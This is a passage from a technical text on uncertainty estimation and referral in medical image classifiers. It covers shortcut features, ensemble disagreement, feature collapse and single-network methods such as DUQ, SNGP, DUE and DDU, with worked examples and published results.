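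In linear regression, the random weights average to 0, so they raise the variance without changing the mean prediction, and the case goes to a human. In a neural network, the hidden units transform the disturbed values before they are averaged, so the mean prediction can change. Many approximate methods avoid this loss of accuracy because they also push unused weights towards 0. The accuracy figures do not measure how many of the additional errors were silent, since some of the corrupted images may also have had high uncertainty.

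Izmailov and colleagues propose a prior with a low variance for weights that the training data do not determine, and it improved accuracy under shift. In the two-feature example, however, this prior removes most of the rise in epistemic variance that would warn of the shift. Reducing the prior variance of the second weight from 1 to 0.01 lowers the epistemic variance at (1, 1) from 1.01 to 0.0199, or from about 100 times the value for a training case to about twice that value.

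## Shortcut features and agreement on the same wrong answer

In the earlier two-feature example, the features were uncorrelated in training, so a model could learn their separate effects. But many medical datasets contain features that nearly always occur together. Suppose clinicians at one hospital place a ruler beside almost every malignant lesion they photograph. A classifier trained there can learn to recognize the lesion, the ruler or both, and its accuracy on that hospital's images will hardly differ whichever it learns. The ruler is a *shortcut feature*, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not in general.

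A classifier that relies on rulers will make errors at a hospital that uses them differently. Uncertainty-based referral can catch these errors only if the classifier is less confident when features conflict, or if the members of an ensemble rely on different features and therefore disagree.

### Evidence from X-rays and skin images

The best-known medical study of shortcuts, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), used chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and Indiana University. From the image alone, a network correctly identified the source of 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images.

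The hospital an image came from was useful for predicting pneumonia because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images showed it, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images. In the combined data, 91% of the images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and 80% of those without it came from the NIH. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

A pneumonia network trained on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the two hospitals combined. This overstated its ability to recognize pneumonia, because its AUC was only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH, where recognizing the hospital doesn't help. On the Indiana images its AUC was 0.815, so it was not clearly worse there than within either training hospital. The confidence interval for Indiana was wide (0.745 to 0.885) because only 39 of the images showed pneumonia.

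To test this explanation, Zech and colleagues built training sets with 10,000 patients from each of the two hospitals and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When both hospitals had the same rate, the network performed about equally well on new images from those hospitals and on images from Indiana. When one hospital's rate was roughly ten times the other's, performance improved on new images from the two training hospitals but not on the Indiana images.

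Zech and colleagues examined calibration but did not test referral. A well-calibrated model has a calibration slope of 1. Their slopes ranged from 0.047, for a network trained on Mount Sinai images and tested on NIH images, to 10.4, for a network trained on NIH images and tested on Mount Sinai images. A slope of 10.4 means the observed pneumonia rate rose about ten times as fast as the predicted probability. Many Mount Sinai patients with pneumonia may therefore have received a low predicted probability and passed a confidence threshold chosen at the NIH. The difference in prevalence between the two sites could explain these slopes even without a shortcut.

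Training data for COVID-19 classifiers made shortcuts even easier to learn. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced a common design in which every positive image came from one source and every negative image from another. They combined 408 positive X-rays, mostly collected from scientific publications and websites, with 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. Any systematic difference between the two sources therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

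The networks did well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. Simpler models lost as much. Maps of the most influential image regions often highlighted the image edges and the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. When DeGrave and colleagues swapped these letters between a positive and a negative image, the predicted odds of COVID-19 changed more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbone region to the top edge of the image also raised the odds.

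These edits show that a shortcut can change a classifier's confidence, but DeGrave and colleagues did not measure how many errors were confident enough to be accepted. They also found that some shortcuts, such as the patient's position, carried over to the external images. A test at one new hospital can therefore miss a shortcut that also works there.

How a dataset is assembled seems to affect whether it contains shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes networks that test whether a single property, such as sharpness or contrast, can separate positive from negative images. Either property alone was enough in COVIDx, a public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* lists shortcut learning as a major reason a review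 one year into the pandemic found no clinically viable models.

Surgical pen marks can mislead skin classifiers in the same way. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* describes an earlier study in which a classifier rated several benign moles as more suspicious when the skin beside them was marked, which significantly lowered its specificity. Specificity reflects false alarms at one cut-off, so it does not show whether these errors were confident. Koole and colleagues' observations of markers and white backgrounds are better evidence of confidence because these features coincided with changes in entropy, but the observations were informal.

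This evidence shows that medical classifiers use shortcuts, but it does little to establish whether uncertainty-based referral misses the resulting errors. A small calculation shows how it can miss them.

### A shortcut that reverses at a new site

Suppose a team trains a linear model on 100 cases with two features. The true feature is +1 in half the cases and −1 in the other half, and the label always equals it. The shortcut feature is always ten times the true feature, so the inputs are (1, 10) and (−1, −10). At a new site the shortcut feature has the opposite sign, so a case with a true feature of 1 appears as (1, −10), but its correct label is still +1.

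Any pair of weights that satisfies

$$w_1 + 10\,w_2 = 1$$

fits the training data perfectly. The weights (1, 0) use only the true feature and predict +1 at the new site. The weights (0, 0.1) use only the shortcut and predict −1. Nothing in the training data favours one over the other.

The training method decides between them. Gradient descent starts from random weights and repeatedly changes them in the direction that reduces the error. For a linear model, every change is a multiple of a training input, and here all training inputs are multiples of (1, 10). Gradient descent therefore adjusts the weights along this direction until they fit the data and leaves the perpendicular direction, (10, −1), at its random starting value. The result is

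$$w = \frac{1}{101}\begin{pmatrix}1\\10\end{pmatrix} + \frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{101}}\begin{pmatrix}10\\-1\end{pmatrix}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the part of the starting weights that training did not change. If each starting weight has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1, so does $\varepsilon$. The prediction at the new site is

$$f(1,-10) = -\frac{99}{101} + \frac{20}{\sqrt{101}}\,\varepsilon = -0.98 + 1.99\,\varepsilon$$

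In such models, the shortcut contributes an average of 99% of each prediction on the training data, only because its values are larger. An ensemble of these models predicts −0.98 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.20. The members agree closely, but their average prediction is wrong by about ten standard deviations.

Exact Bayesian inference gives the same average but far more uncertainty. With a prior variance and noise variance of 1, the 100 cases determine the weights along (1, 10) almost completely but contain no information about the direction (10, −1), where the weights keep their prior standard deviation of 1. The table compares the methods, and its last column gives the share of models that correctly predict a positive value.

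| Method | Average prediction | Standard deviation | Models with the correct sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, starting weights with SD 0.1 | −0.98 | 0.20 | Less than 1 in a million |
| Gradient descent, starting weights with SD 1 | −0.98 | 1.99 | 31% |
| Exact posterior | −0.98 | 1.99 | 31% |

All three methods make the same wrong prediction, but the posterior's standard deviation is large enough to trigger referral to a human. The ensemble does not show this uncertainty because its spread in the undetermined direction depends only on how widely the starting weights vary. Engineers choose that variation to make training work, not to express their beliefs about shortcuts. *Weight decay*, a common technique that pulls all weights towards zero during training, would eventually remove the remaining spread.

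More images from the training site do not help. With 10,000 of them, the standard deviation at (1, −10) is still 1.99 for the posterior and 0.20 for the ensemble. In the earlier example with uncorrelated features, by contrast, the exact posterior was certain of the wrong answer. Better inference can therefore expose a shortcut only when the training data do not determine which feature matters.

The example exaggerates the ensemble's failure, because its members agree perfectly on training cases and a threshold just above zero would still refer the new case. Real networks also disagree on familiar images, for instance because of noisy labels, so the threshold has to be high enough to accept most of those images. A small rise in disagreement from a reversed shortcut may stay below it.

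### Why networks prefer the simplest cue

Even a few training cases that break the link between the features can show which one matters. If the shortcut is reversed in 5 of the 100 training cases, the exact posterior predicts 0.91 at (1, −10), which has the correct sign, with a standard deviation of 0.44.

Gradient descent reaches that solution much more slowly. With starting weights of zero and a step size of 0.01 (on half the mean squared error), the model predicts 0.91 for the usual case (1, 10) after one step. It already has the correct sign on 95% of the training cases, but it predicts −0.89 for (1, −10), and that prediction takes about 340 steps to turn positive. A team that stops training once accuracy looks good would keep a model that gets (1, −10) wrong, and every member of an ensemble would follow nearly the same path.

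Here the model relies on the shortcut because its values are large. A deep network can similarly rely on a cue because the cue is simple, as with an overall colour that the network can read directly from the pixels. *Simplicity bias* is the tendency of neural networks to learn the simplest predictive cue and neglect more complex ones. It often helps, because simple rules tend to generalize better than memorized details, but it can also stop a network from learning what it needs.

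In *Anatomy of a Failure*, Oh, Kwark and colleagues (2026) studied this bias in prostate tissue. They used infrared light to image 51 tissue sections from 14 patients, measuring the chemical composition at each point. They then stained the same sections with haematoxylin and eosin (H&E), the standard dyes in pathology, and photographed them in colour. For each type of image, they trained networks to decide whether a small square of tissue (a tile) contained a tumour, and tested them on patients held back from training.

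A classifier trained directly on the infrared images was 76.4% accurate, but the images seemed to contain more information than this classifier used. Another network could convert them into realistic H&E images, and a classifier trained on the converted images was 83.2% accurate, almost as good as the 83.9% from real H&E.

To find the reason, Oh and colleagues removed all spatial detail by replacing each tile with its average colour or infrared spectrum, then retrained the networks. Accuracy fell by more than 20 percentage points on the H&E images but by less than half a point on the infrared ones. The original infrared network and the one trained on averages made the same prediction for 84% of the tiles. The original infrared network therefore made little use of the shape and arrangement of the cells on new patients, although its input included them.

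Oh and colleagues attribute this to the strength of the simple cue. The average spectrum alone classified 82.6% of the training tiles correctly, so only a minority of tiles could push the network to learn anything else. H&E colour predicts the label less well, so the network has to learn textures and shapes. The network relied too heavily on the average spectrum, although this cue, unlike a ruler, does reflect the disease.

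A small tumour barely changes the average spectrum of a tile, so a network that mainly uses the average can easily misclassify the tile as healthy. The infrared networks were much worse than the H&E networks at detecting tumours that filled only a small part of the tile.

The uncertainty results fit this explanation. The expected calibration error was 0.16 for the infrared networks and 0.11 for the H&E networks. Oh and colleagues also tested 11 epistemic scores, computed from a single network's internal features, raw outputs or gradients. For each score, they removed between 1% and 90% of the tiles, starting with the most uncertain, and compared the calibration error on the remaining tiles with the error after random removal. The infrared networks did worse than the H&E networks on all 11 scores. Oh and colleagues suggest that unusual tissue differs mainly in structure, which the infrared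 networks hardly represent, so they encode it much like familiar tissue.

Of these studies, this one comes closest to linking simplicity bias with silent errors, but the link is incomplete. It reports calibration among the remaining tiles rather than the share of errors caught, and its 11 scores do not include ensemble disagreement or Monte Carlo dropout. The test patients came from the same hospital as the training patients. Experts also labelled the tissue from H&E images, which may have favoured the H&E networks.

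Networks that share a preference for simple cues can still differ. Oh and colleagues compared the last-layer representations of networks trained on different groups of patients and found that the infrared networks were less alike than the H&E networks. Networks trained on the same patients, as in a normal ensemble, may be more similar.

### What ensemble disagreement measures

Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, ask how ensemble disagreement, which comes only from random starting weights and the random order of the training images, relates to epistemic uncertainty. They use the *bootstrap*, which imitates collecting a new dataset by randomly changing how much each training case counts. Retraining on many such datasets, each with several random starts, gives an estimate of mutual information that splits into two parts:

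$$\mathrm{MI}_{\text{bootstrap}} = \mathrm{MI}_{\text{data}} + \mathrm{MI}_{\text{training}}$$

$\mathrm{MI}_{\text{data}}$ reflects how much predictions would change if the model were trained on a different sample of cases. $\mathrm{MI}_{\text{training}}$ reflects the randomness of the training procedure and is approximately what a deep ensemble measures.

In four experiments, the part of epistemic uncertainty due to the data was 0.21 to 0.55 times as large as the part due to training randomness. Jain and Bates conclude that ensembles work well because they capture most of the epistemic uncertainty. The highest ratio, 0.55, came from their only medical dataset, which has 900 training images of skin lesions. The ensemble's estimate there was about 0.83 times the part due to training randomness, so it captured only a little over half of the bootstrap total. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training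 images, the ensemble captured almost 80%.

The bootstrap would not reveal a shortcut either. In the reversed-shortcut example, every reweighted dataset still contains only inputs in which the shortcut is ten times the true feature, so $\mathrm{MI}_{\text{data}}$ is zero and the spread stays at 0.20. The proof that the bootstrap estimate approaches the Bayesian value as the data grow does not apply here. It assumes that the model can represent the true relation and that enough data would determine its weights, and a perfect shortcut violates the second assumption. Jain and Bates acknowledge that both assumptions can be unrealistic for neural networks.

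They also suggest that training a larger ensemble may reduce uncertainty more effectively than collecting more data. If the models rely on a shortcut, a larger ensemble would only estimate the wrong answer more precisely. More data would help if it came from a site where the shortcut fails.

### How separate networks reach the same function

Networks trained from different random starts can have very different weights and still make nearly the same predictions. Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026), in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, found this in networks that process graphs. A graph is a set of connected points, called nodes, such as the atoms of a molecule or the junctions of a road network. The networks they tested repeatedly combine each node's information with that of its neighbours.

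On the main classification tasks tested by Vieira and colleagues, an ensemble of five graph networks assigned the correct labels less than 1% more probability than a single network, compared with about 20% in well-known studies of image classifiers. The members hardly disagreed, and most of the gain came from slightly more accurate predictions. On shifted data, the gain stayed below 3%. To check whether the members had also reached the same weights, the researchers averaged the weights into one network. The averaged network generally performed worse than a single member, as expected if the members computed nearly the same function with different weights.

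Their explanation is that combining neighbours' information makes predictions change smoothly across the graph. They measure smoothness with an energy $E$, which for simple graphs is the sum of the squared differences between connected nodes. If all members fit the training nodes exactly, the total variance between members is limited by

$$V \leq \frac{\rho - E_{\min}}{\lambda}$$

where $\rho$ is an upper limit on the members' average energy, $E_{\min}$ is the lowest energy that fits the training labels, and $\lambda$ is larger when the other nodes are well connected to the training nodes.

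Suppose three nodes are in a row and the end nodes have training labels 0 and 1. A prediction $z$ for the middle node has energy $z^2 + (1-z)^2$, which has a minimum of 0.5 at $z = 0.5$. Here $\lambda = 2$, so if the average energy is at most 0.52, the variance is at most 0.01 and the standard deviation at most 0.1. This limit holds even if the middle node's true value is 0 or 1, because it comes from the networks' tendency to make smooth predictions, whether or not smoothness suits the data.

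The explanation applies to networks that combine neighbours in this way and does not transfer directly to image classifiers, whose ensemble members disagree more. But it shows that members with different random starts can still share a strong assumption built into their design, so their disagreement does not reflect the possibility that this assumption is wrong.

Outside the range of the training data, every ordinary ReLU network eventually behaves like a linear function, as the earlier proof about distant inputs showed. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained an ensemble to predict a quantity that falls with the square of the distance from a centre, then tested it at distances outside the training range. The average error was 2.42, but the disagreement between members was only 0.09 times as large. They attribute this to the members' shared form, since all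 of them continue in a straight line in the same direction while the true function curves.

In another test, the true function was a wave that stays between −1 and 1. Outside the training range, a six-member ensemble had average errors above 4, and the disagreement among its members was about a quarter of the error. These are small regression problems with two input features. Rocha and colleagues point to evidence that the outputs of networks with many inputs, such as image classifiers, instead tend to approach a constant as inputs become less familiar. That constant is the best single prediction for the training data as a whole.

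For a classifier, that constant is the share of each class in the training data. If the classes are equally common, the prediction becomes uncertain and the case goes to a human. But if a classifier learned from data like the NIH X-rays, where 1.2% of images showed pneumonia, the constant would be 98.8% confidence in "no pneumonia". All ensemble members would approach the same value, so their average confidence and agreement would be high. This is an inference from the general pattern, not a result from a test on medical data.

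### Members that share a pretrained backbone

Medical datasets are often small, so developers commonly start from a pretrained network, or *backbone*. They may freeze it and train only a small head for the medical task, as Mardhani did with RETFound. Training ten heads takes far less computation than training ten full networks, but it removes much of what could make the ensemble members differ.

Jain and Bates used this design for their skin lesion experiment. A frozen network pretrained on everyday photographs turned each image into 2,048 numbers, and the ensemble was ten small networks trained on these numbers. Jain and Bates did not compare it with ten separately trained backbones, so the experiment does not show how much sharing the frozen network reduced disagreement.

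Some loss is unavoidable, however. If the backbone gives a malignant and a benign lesion the same 2,048 numbers, each head must make the same prediction for both. Adding heads cannot reveal uncertainty about the difference between the lesions, because those numbers don't contain it. The heads can still disagree by using the numbers differently, so an ensemble with a shared backbone can still be useful.

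Fine-tuning also changes the backbone's weights during training, so the members can vary more, but they still start from the same point. In the reversed-shortcut example, members that start from identical weights and train on the same data make identical predictions, so the spread falls from 0.20 to 0. Real members would differ a little because each has its own new final layer and sees the images in a different order. A hospital that buys a "five-model ensemble" should therefore ask whether the five networks were pretrained separately or only have separate heads.

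### Ensembles trained to disagree

If ordinary training leads ensemble members to agree on the same wrong answer, developers can change the training. *Agree to Disagree* (Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues, 2022) proposes training the members one after another. Each new member is trained to fit the labelled data and to disagree with the earlier members on unlabelled images from a different source.

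The reversed-shortcut example shows why this can work. The first member relies on the shortcut and predicts −0.98 at (1, −10). The second member must also satisfy $w_1 + 10w_2 = 1$, but training now rewards it for disagreeing with the first at the new site. With weights of 0.99 and 0.001, it still fits every training case and predicts +0.98. The two predictions average 0 with a standard deviation of 0.98, so the system refers the case. Both members must still predict 1 on inputs such as (1, 10), where the shortcut holds, so the system accepts those cases.

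*Diversify and Disambiguate* by Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) describes a related method with several heads on a shared backbone. The method trains the heads to fit the labelled data while making their predictions on unlabelled images from the place of use as independent of each other as possible. A developer then picks the best head by using a few additional labels or by inspecting which parts of the image each head uses.

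Both papers report that the methods can find members that rely on the intended feature instead of the shortcut, mainly on benchmarks built to contain a known shortcut. Pagliardini and colleagues also report better uncertainty estimates. For referral, the hospital does not need to know which member is right, because disagreement between members is enough to send the case to a human.

The methods need unlabelled images in which the shortcut and the true feature indicate different diagnoses. A hospital can collect these images without waiting for diagnoses, but only once it knows where it will use the classifier. If rulers also accompany malignant lesions in the unlabelled images, those images can't be used to train the members to disagree about the ruler. The developer also has to choose how strongly to reward disagreement, since too strong a reward can make members worse on ordinary cases.

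Members can also disagree because of a feature that is irrelevant to the label. Suppose the new device adds a bright border, a third feature that was always 0 in training and is always 1 at the new site. The second member can then satisfy the training objective by giving the border a large weight while still relying on the shortcut. With a border weight of 1.96, it predicts +0.98 for the reversed case, but it also predicts 2.96 instead of 1 for a new case on which the shortcut still works. The members then disagree on every image from the new site, so their disagreement no longer distinguishes errors from correct predictions.

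Oh and colleagues tested a method of this type on the infrared images. They trained five heads together and penalized them when small changes to the input affected their predictions in similar ways. The method needs no images from another site. Accuracy rose from 76.4% to 79.6%, compared with 79.1% for Monte Carlo dropout. However, the confidence intervals were about 6 percentage points or more on each side, and both results were below the 83.2% from the converted H&E images. The comparison covers only accuracy, so it does not show whether the heads disagreed on the tiles they got wrong.

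Changing the input helped more than encouraging disagreement. A network that combined the infrared images with the converted H&E images reached 84.7%. The conversion made the shapes of cells and glands easier to learn, but it required paired images of the same tissue and knowing in advance that H&E shows what matters for the diagnosis.

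## Feature collapse

The *encoder* of an image classifier, the part before the last layer, turns each image into an internal representation. The encoder is trained only to separate the classes, so it may discard every other difference between images. An image unlike any in the training set can then have nearly the same representation as a familiar one. The name *feature collapse* for this effect comes from *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* by van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020).

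In one example, two measurements, $x_1$ and $x_2$, both vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Apart from occasional noise, the label depends only on the sign of $x_1$, so the most accurate classifier ignores $x_2$. A new case has $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 1000$. If $x_2$ is a medical measurement, a human should look at such an abnormal value, but if it is the temperature on a distant planet, the classifier is right to ignore it. The training data look the same either way, so the encoder can't learn from them which differences to keep.

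### An encoder that drops its second input

Suppose the encoder has learned to output only the first measurement:

$$h(x_1, x_2) = x_1$$

The ordinary case (1, 0) and the abnormal case (1, 1000) then have the same representation, 1. For any uncertainty score $u$ that depends only on the representation,

$$u\bigl(h(1, 0)\bigr) = u(1) = u\bigl(h(1, 1000)\bigr)$$

Even a perfect score cannot distinguish the two cases. In the earlier regression example, where the second feature was always 0 in training, exact Bayesian inference gave a high epistemic variance of 1.01 at (1, 1). If the same model receives only $h$, its variance at (1, 1) is 1/101, or 0.0099, the same as for a training case. Inference is exact in both calculations, but in the second the encoder has already discarded the feature that distinguished the input from the training data.

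An ensemble of complete networks has several encoders, so it can still detect the difference if some of them keep $x_2$, but sometimes none do. On a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents, van Amersfoort and colleagues found that all ensemble members separated the classes with nearly the same diagonal line. The ensemble was uncertain near this line and confident everywhere else, even far from the data.

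### Keeping inputs apart

The proposed cure is to tie distances between representations to distances between inputs. For any two inputs $x$ and $x'$, the encoder should satisfy

$$L_1 \lVert x - x' \rVert \;\leq\; \lVert h(x) - h(x') \rVert \;\leq\; L_2 \lVert x - x' \rVert$$

with fixed positive numbers $L_1$ and $L_2$. Such an encoder is called *bi-Lipschitz*. The lower limit rules out collapse, and the upper limit stops small changes such as noise from moving the representation a long way. The encoder that drops $x_2$ violates the lower limit for every positive $L_1$, because (1, 0) and (1, 1000) are 1,000 apart but have the same representation. An encoder with the two outputs $x_1$ and $0.1x_2$ satisfies the inequality with $L_1 = 0.1$ and $L_2 = 1$. It places the two cases 100 apart, which a distance-based score would easily detect.

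Most methods try to satisfy this inequality by combining residual connections with spectral normalization. A *residual connection* adds a block's input to its output, so the block computes $x + g(x)$. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) uses a known result about such blocks. If the values of $g$ for any two inputs are at most $\alpha$ times as far apart as the inputs, with $\alpha$ below 1, then adding $g$ can reduce or increase the distance between the inputs by at most a share $\alpha$. The block's outputs are therefore between $1-\alpha$ and $1+\alpha$ times as far apart as its inputs.

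*Spectral normalization* is meant to keep $\alpha$ small. The spectral norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. At every training step, the software estimates this norm and scales the matrix down if the norm exceeds a chosen cap.

The guarantee is weak in practice because the limits multiply from block to block. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and ten blocks, $L_1$ is about 0.001 and $L_2$ about 58, so the encoder could shrink the difference between two inputs to about a thousandth of its size and still satisfy the inequality.

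Developers also choose caps too high for the proof to hold. In *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021), van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues used a cap of 3, the lowest value that did not noticeably reduce accuracy. But a block can lose an input completely even when $g$ has a norm of only 1. If $g(x_1, x_2) = (0, -x_2)$, the block's output $x + g(x)$ is $(x_1, 0)$, which no longer depends on the second input. The paper also acknowledges that the network's steps for reducing image resolution are not bi-Lipschitz. *probly* (2026), which describes current uncertainty methods, accordingly calls such encoders only approximately bi-Lipschitz.

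### Four methods that need only one network

DUQ, SNGP, DUE and DDU each estimate uncertainty with one network and one pass per image. DUQ (deterministic uncertainty quantification), from the 2020 paper that named feature collapse, replaces the softmax layer with distances. It learns a typical point, or centroid, $e_c$ for each class and computes

$$K_c(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert W_c\, h(x) - e_c \rVert^2}{2n\sigma^2}\right)$$

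where $W_c$ is a learned matrix, $n$ is the length of the centroid and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the value falls with distance. Training pushes $K_c$ towards 1 for the true class and towards 0 for the others, while each centroid follows a moving average of its class's training images. A *gradient penalty* against collapse keeps the gradient of the summed $K_c$ values, taken with respect to the image, close to a length of 1. At test time, DUQ predicts the class with the highest $K_c$, and a low highest value means high uncertainty.

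van Amersfoort and colleagues trained DUQ on CIFAR-10 and measured how well its uncertainty separated CIFAR-10 test images from photographs of house numbers. The AUROC was 0.861 without the penalty and 0.927 with it, compared with 0.906 for a softmax network and 0.933 for a five-member ensemble. The penalty reduced accuracy from 94.2% to 93.2%. In a test with pictures of clothing and handwritten digits, the penalty hardly mattered. DUQ reached 0.948 without it and at best 0.955 with it, while a softmax network reached 0.843, so nearly all of that gain came from the distance-based output.

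The paper acknowledges that the penalty controls the length of the gradient but not its direction. A function equal to $x_1$ ignores $x_2$ but incurs no penalty, because its gradient, (1, 0), has length exactly 1. DUQ was also hard to train on larger problems. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that DUQ failed on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet until the gradient penalty was replaced with spectral normalization and the settings were carefully tuned.

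SNGP, the method of Liu and colleagues, applies spectral normalization to the encoder and uses an approximate Gaussian process with an RBF kernel as the last layer. An exact Gaussian process would be too slow for large datasets, so SNGP first converts the representation into $D$ random waves:

$$\phi(x) = \sqrt{2/D}\,\cos\bigl(W h(x) + b\bigr)$$

The values in $W$ and $b$ are random and stay fixed. Training learns the encoder and a weight vector $\beta_k$ for each class $k$. During the final pass through the training data, the software computes a covariance matrix $\Sigma_k$ from the waves of the training images. For a new image, the logit of class $k$ has mean $\phi^\top \beta_k$ and variance $\phi^\top \Sigma_k\, \phi$, and SNGP averages the softmax probabilities over this distribution.

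The variance depends on the new image only through $h(x)$, as the version of the formula in *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (2025) also shows. Two images with the same representation therefore have the same variance, which is why SNGP needs the encoder constraint that Mardhani's retinal head lacked.

Liu and colleagues tested the two parts separately. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and measured how well uncertainty detected CIFAR-100 images, using the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. An ordinary network scored 0.835, spectral normalization of the encoder alone 0.859, the Gaussian process last layer alone 0.887 and full SNGP 0.905. A ten-member ensemble scored 0.888. Both parts improved detection, but the Gaussian process layer improved it more.

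Gillis and Trappenberg rate SNGP among the strongest single-network methods, but note that it does not capture uncertainty between distinct solutions. If one solution relies on the ruler beside a lesion and another on the lesion itself, an SNGP network contains only one of them.

DUE (deterministic uncertainty estimation), from the 2021 paper, addresses a weakness of SNGP's random waves. Their number is fixed, so enough training data removes the uncertainty about all their weights, and the variance shrinks even where there are no data. In a one-dimensional test, SNGP's uncertainty outside the training data was large with 1,000 training points and very small with 1 million. DUE instead summarizes the training data with a few learned *inducing points* in representation space (ten for CIFAR-10), which keeps uncertainty high in regions without data. It trains these points together with a spectrally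 normalized encoder and uses predictive entropy as its score.

van Amersfoort and colleagues also prove that training an encoder and a Gaussian process together encourages collapse. The training objective contains a penalty that increases with $\ln \det(K + \sigma^2 I)$, where $K$ holds the kernel values between training inputs. For two inputs with kernel value $k$ and a noise variance of 0.1, the determinant is $1.21 - k^2$. It falls from 1.21 when their representations are far apart ($k = 0$) to 0.21 when they coincide ($k = 1$), so the encoder can lower the penalty by moving inputs together.

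In distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from images of house numbers, DUE reached an AUROC of 0.958, compared with 0.940 for SNGP and 0.967 for a five-member ensemble. Two earlier methods of the same type scored 0.498 and 0.876 without the constraint on the encoder and about 0.96 with it. That comparison may overstate the constraint's effect because the unconstrained versions also used a different network design.

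The DUE paper also tests referral on a dataset of about 750 cases from the Infant Health and Development Program, where the task was to predict how much each individual would benefit from a treatment. In a version with added dataset shift, referring the most uncertain half of the cases left a root-mean-square error of 1.05, compared with 1.63 after random referral. For a five-member ensemble, the errors were 1.19 and 1.74. DUE's uncertainty was therefore useful under this shift, though the inputs were tables of measurements rather than images.

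DDU (deep deterministic uncertainty) is the simplest of the four. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, train an ordinary softmax classifier with residual connections and spectral normalization. Afterwards they compute the mean and covariance of the training representations in each class, which gives one Gaussian distribution per class. For a new image with representation $z$, they add up the class densities, weighted by how common each class is:

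$$q(z) = \sum_c q(z \mid c)\, q(c)$$

Low density indicates an unfamiliar image, and high softmax entropy indicates an ambiguous one. A hospital would need a separate threshold for each measure, because density does not distinguish ambiguous images from clear ones.

The table shows how well each method separated CIFAR-10 test images from three other datasets in their experiments. The values are AUROCs.

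| Method | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.944 | 0.894 | 0.884 |
| DUQ | 0.937 | 0.859 | 0.868 |
| SNGP | 0.940 | 0.911 | 0.900 |
| DDU | 0.979 | 0.913 | 0.911 |
| Five-member ensemble, predictive entropy | 0.977 | 0.921 | 0.901 |

DDU matched the ensemble with about a fifth of the compute. Its lead over softmax entropy was smaller on CIFAR-100, whose photographs resemble the training images, than on house numbers. On ImageNet-O, a set of natural photographs chosen to mislead classifiers, softmax entropy was no better than chance. DDU scored only 0.594 there with a standard residual network, and 0.517 with a network that has no residual connections.

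A later variant, in *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), makes spectral normalization optional and computes densities from intermediate layers, which may still contain differences that the last layer has lost.

### Results under gradual shift

Most of these experiments test how well a method detects unfamiliar images rather than how well it catches errors. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (Postels, Segu and colleagues, 2021) therefore tested DUQ, SNGP, DDU and related methods under increasingly strong shifts. One task was classifying images with artificial corruptions. The other was labelling every pixel of street scenes, in corrupted photographs and under more realistic shifts in a driving simulator.

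Postels and colleagues use "calibration" to mean how closely uncertainty follows the model's performance as the data change, not the expected calibration error. The methods handled the realistic tasks and detected unfamiliar data well, but they were poorly calibrated under both artificial and realistic shifts, which Postels and colleagues conclude undermines the methods' practical use. SNGP's own results are compatible with that conclusion. SNGP lowered the expected calibration error on corrupted CIFAR-10 images from 0.153 to 0.090, but a lower expected calibration error does not ensure a better ranking of errors.

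Postels and colleagues also found that some techniques against collapse were only weakly related to detection or calibration. If collapse caused most of the failures, stronger protection against it should have helped more consistently. But the limits these techniques impose are loose in practice, so the techniques may not prevent collapse. The study used no medical images, so it does not show how often collapse occurs in medical classifiers.

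### Whether pixel distance is worth preserving

The inequality requires a measure of distance between inputs. With spectral normalization, this is the ordinary Euclidean distance between pixel values, and Postels and colleagues note that a fixed distance is hard to choose for complex data. A medical example shows the difficulty. Take a greyscale retinal photograph of 224 × 224 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1. If a new camera makes every pixel brighter by 0.05, the image moves a distance of

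$$\sqrt{224^2 \times 0.05^2} = 11.2$$

A tiny haemorrhage that darkens a 5 × 5 pixel patch by 0.5 matters for the diagnosis, but it moves the image by a Euclidean distance of only 2.5, less than a quarter of the distance produced by the harmless change.

An encoder can reverse this order only if $L_2$ is at least about 4.5 times $L_1$. Liu and colleagues argue that a bi-Lipschitz encoder usually preserves a meaningful distance instead of the pixel distance, because the upper limit makes it less sensitive to meaningless changes and the lower limit preserves meaningful ones. Loose limits allow this, but the inequality doesn't distinguish meaningful changes from meaningless ones. Under the ten-block limits calculated above, the encoder could also shrink the haemorrhage's distance from 2.5 to about 0.002, which is effectively collapse. Tight limits prevent this but force the encoder to respond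 strongly to the camera. Every image from the new camera would then look unfamiliar, and the score would indicate which dataset an image came from instead of whether its prediction is wrong.

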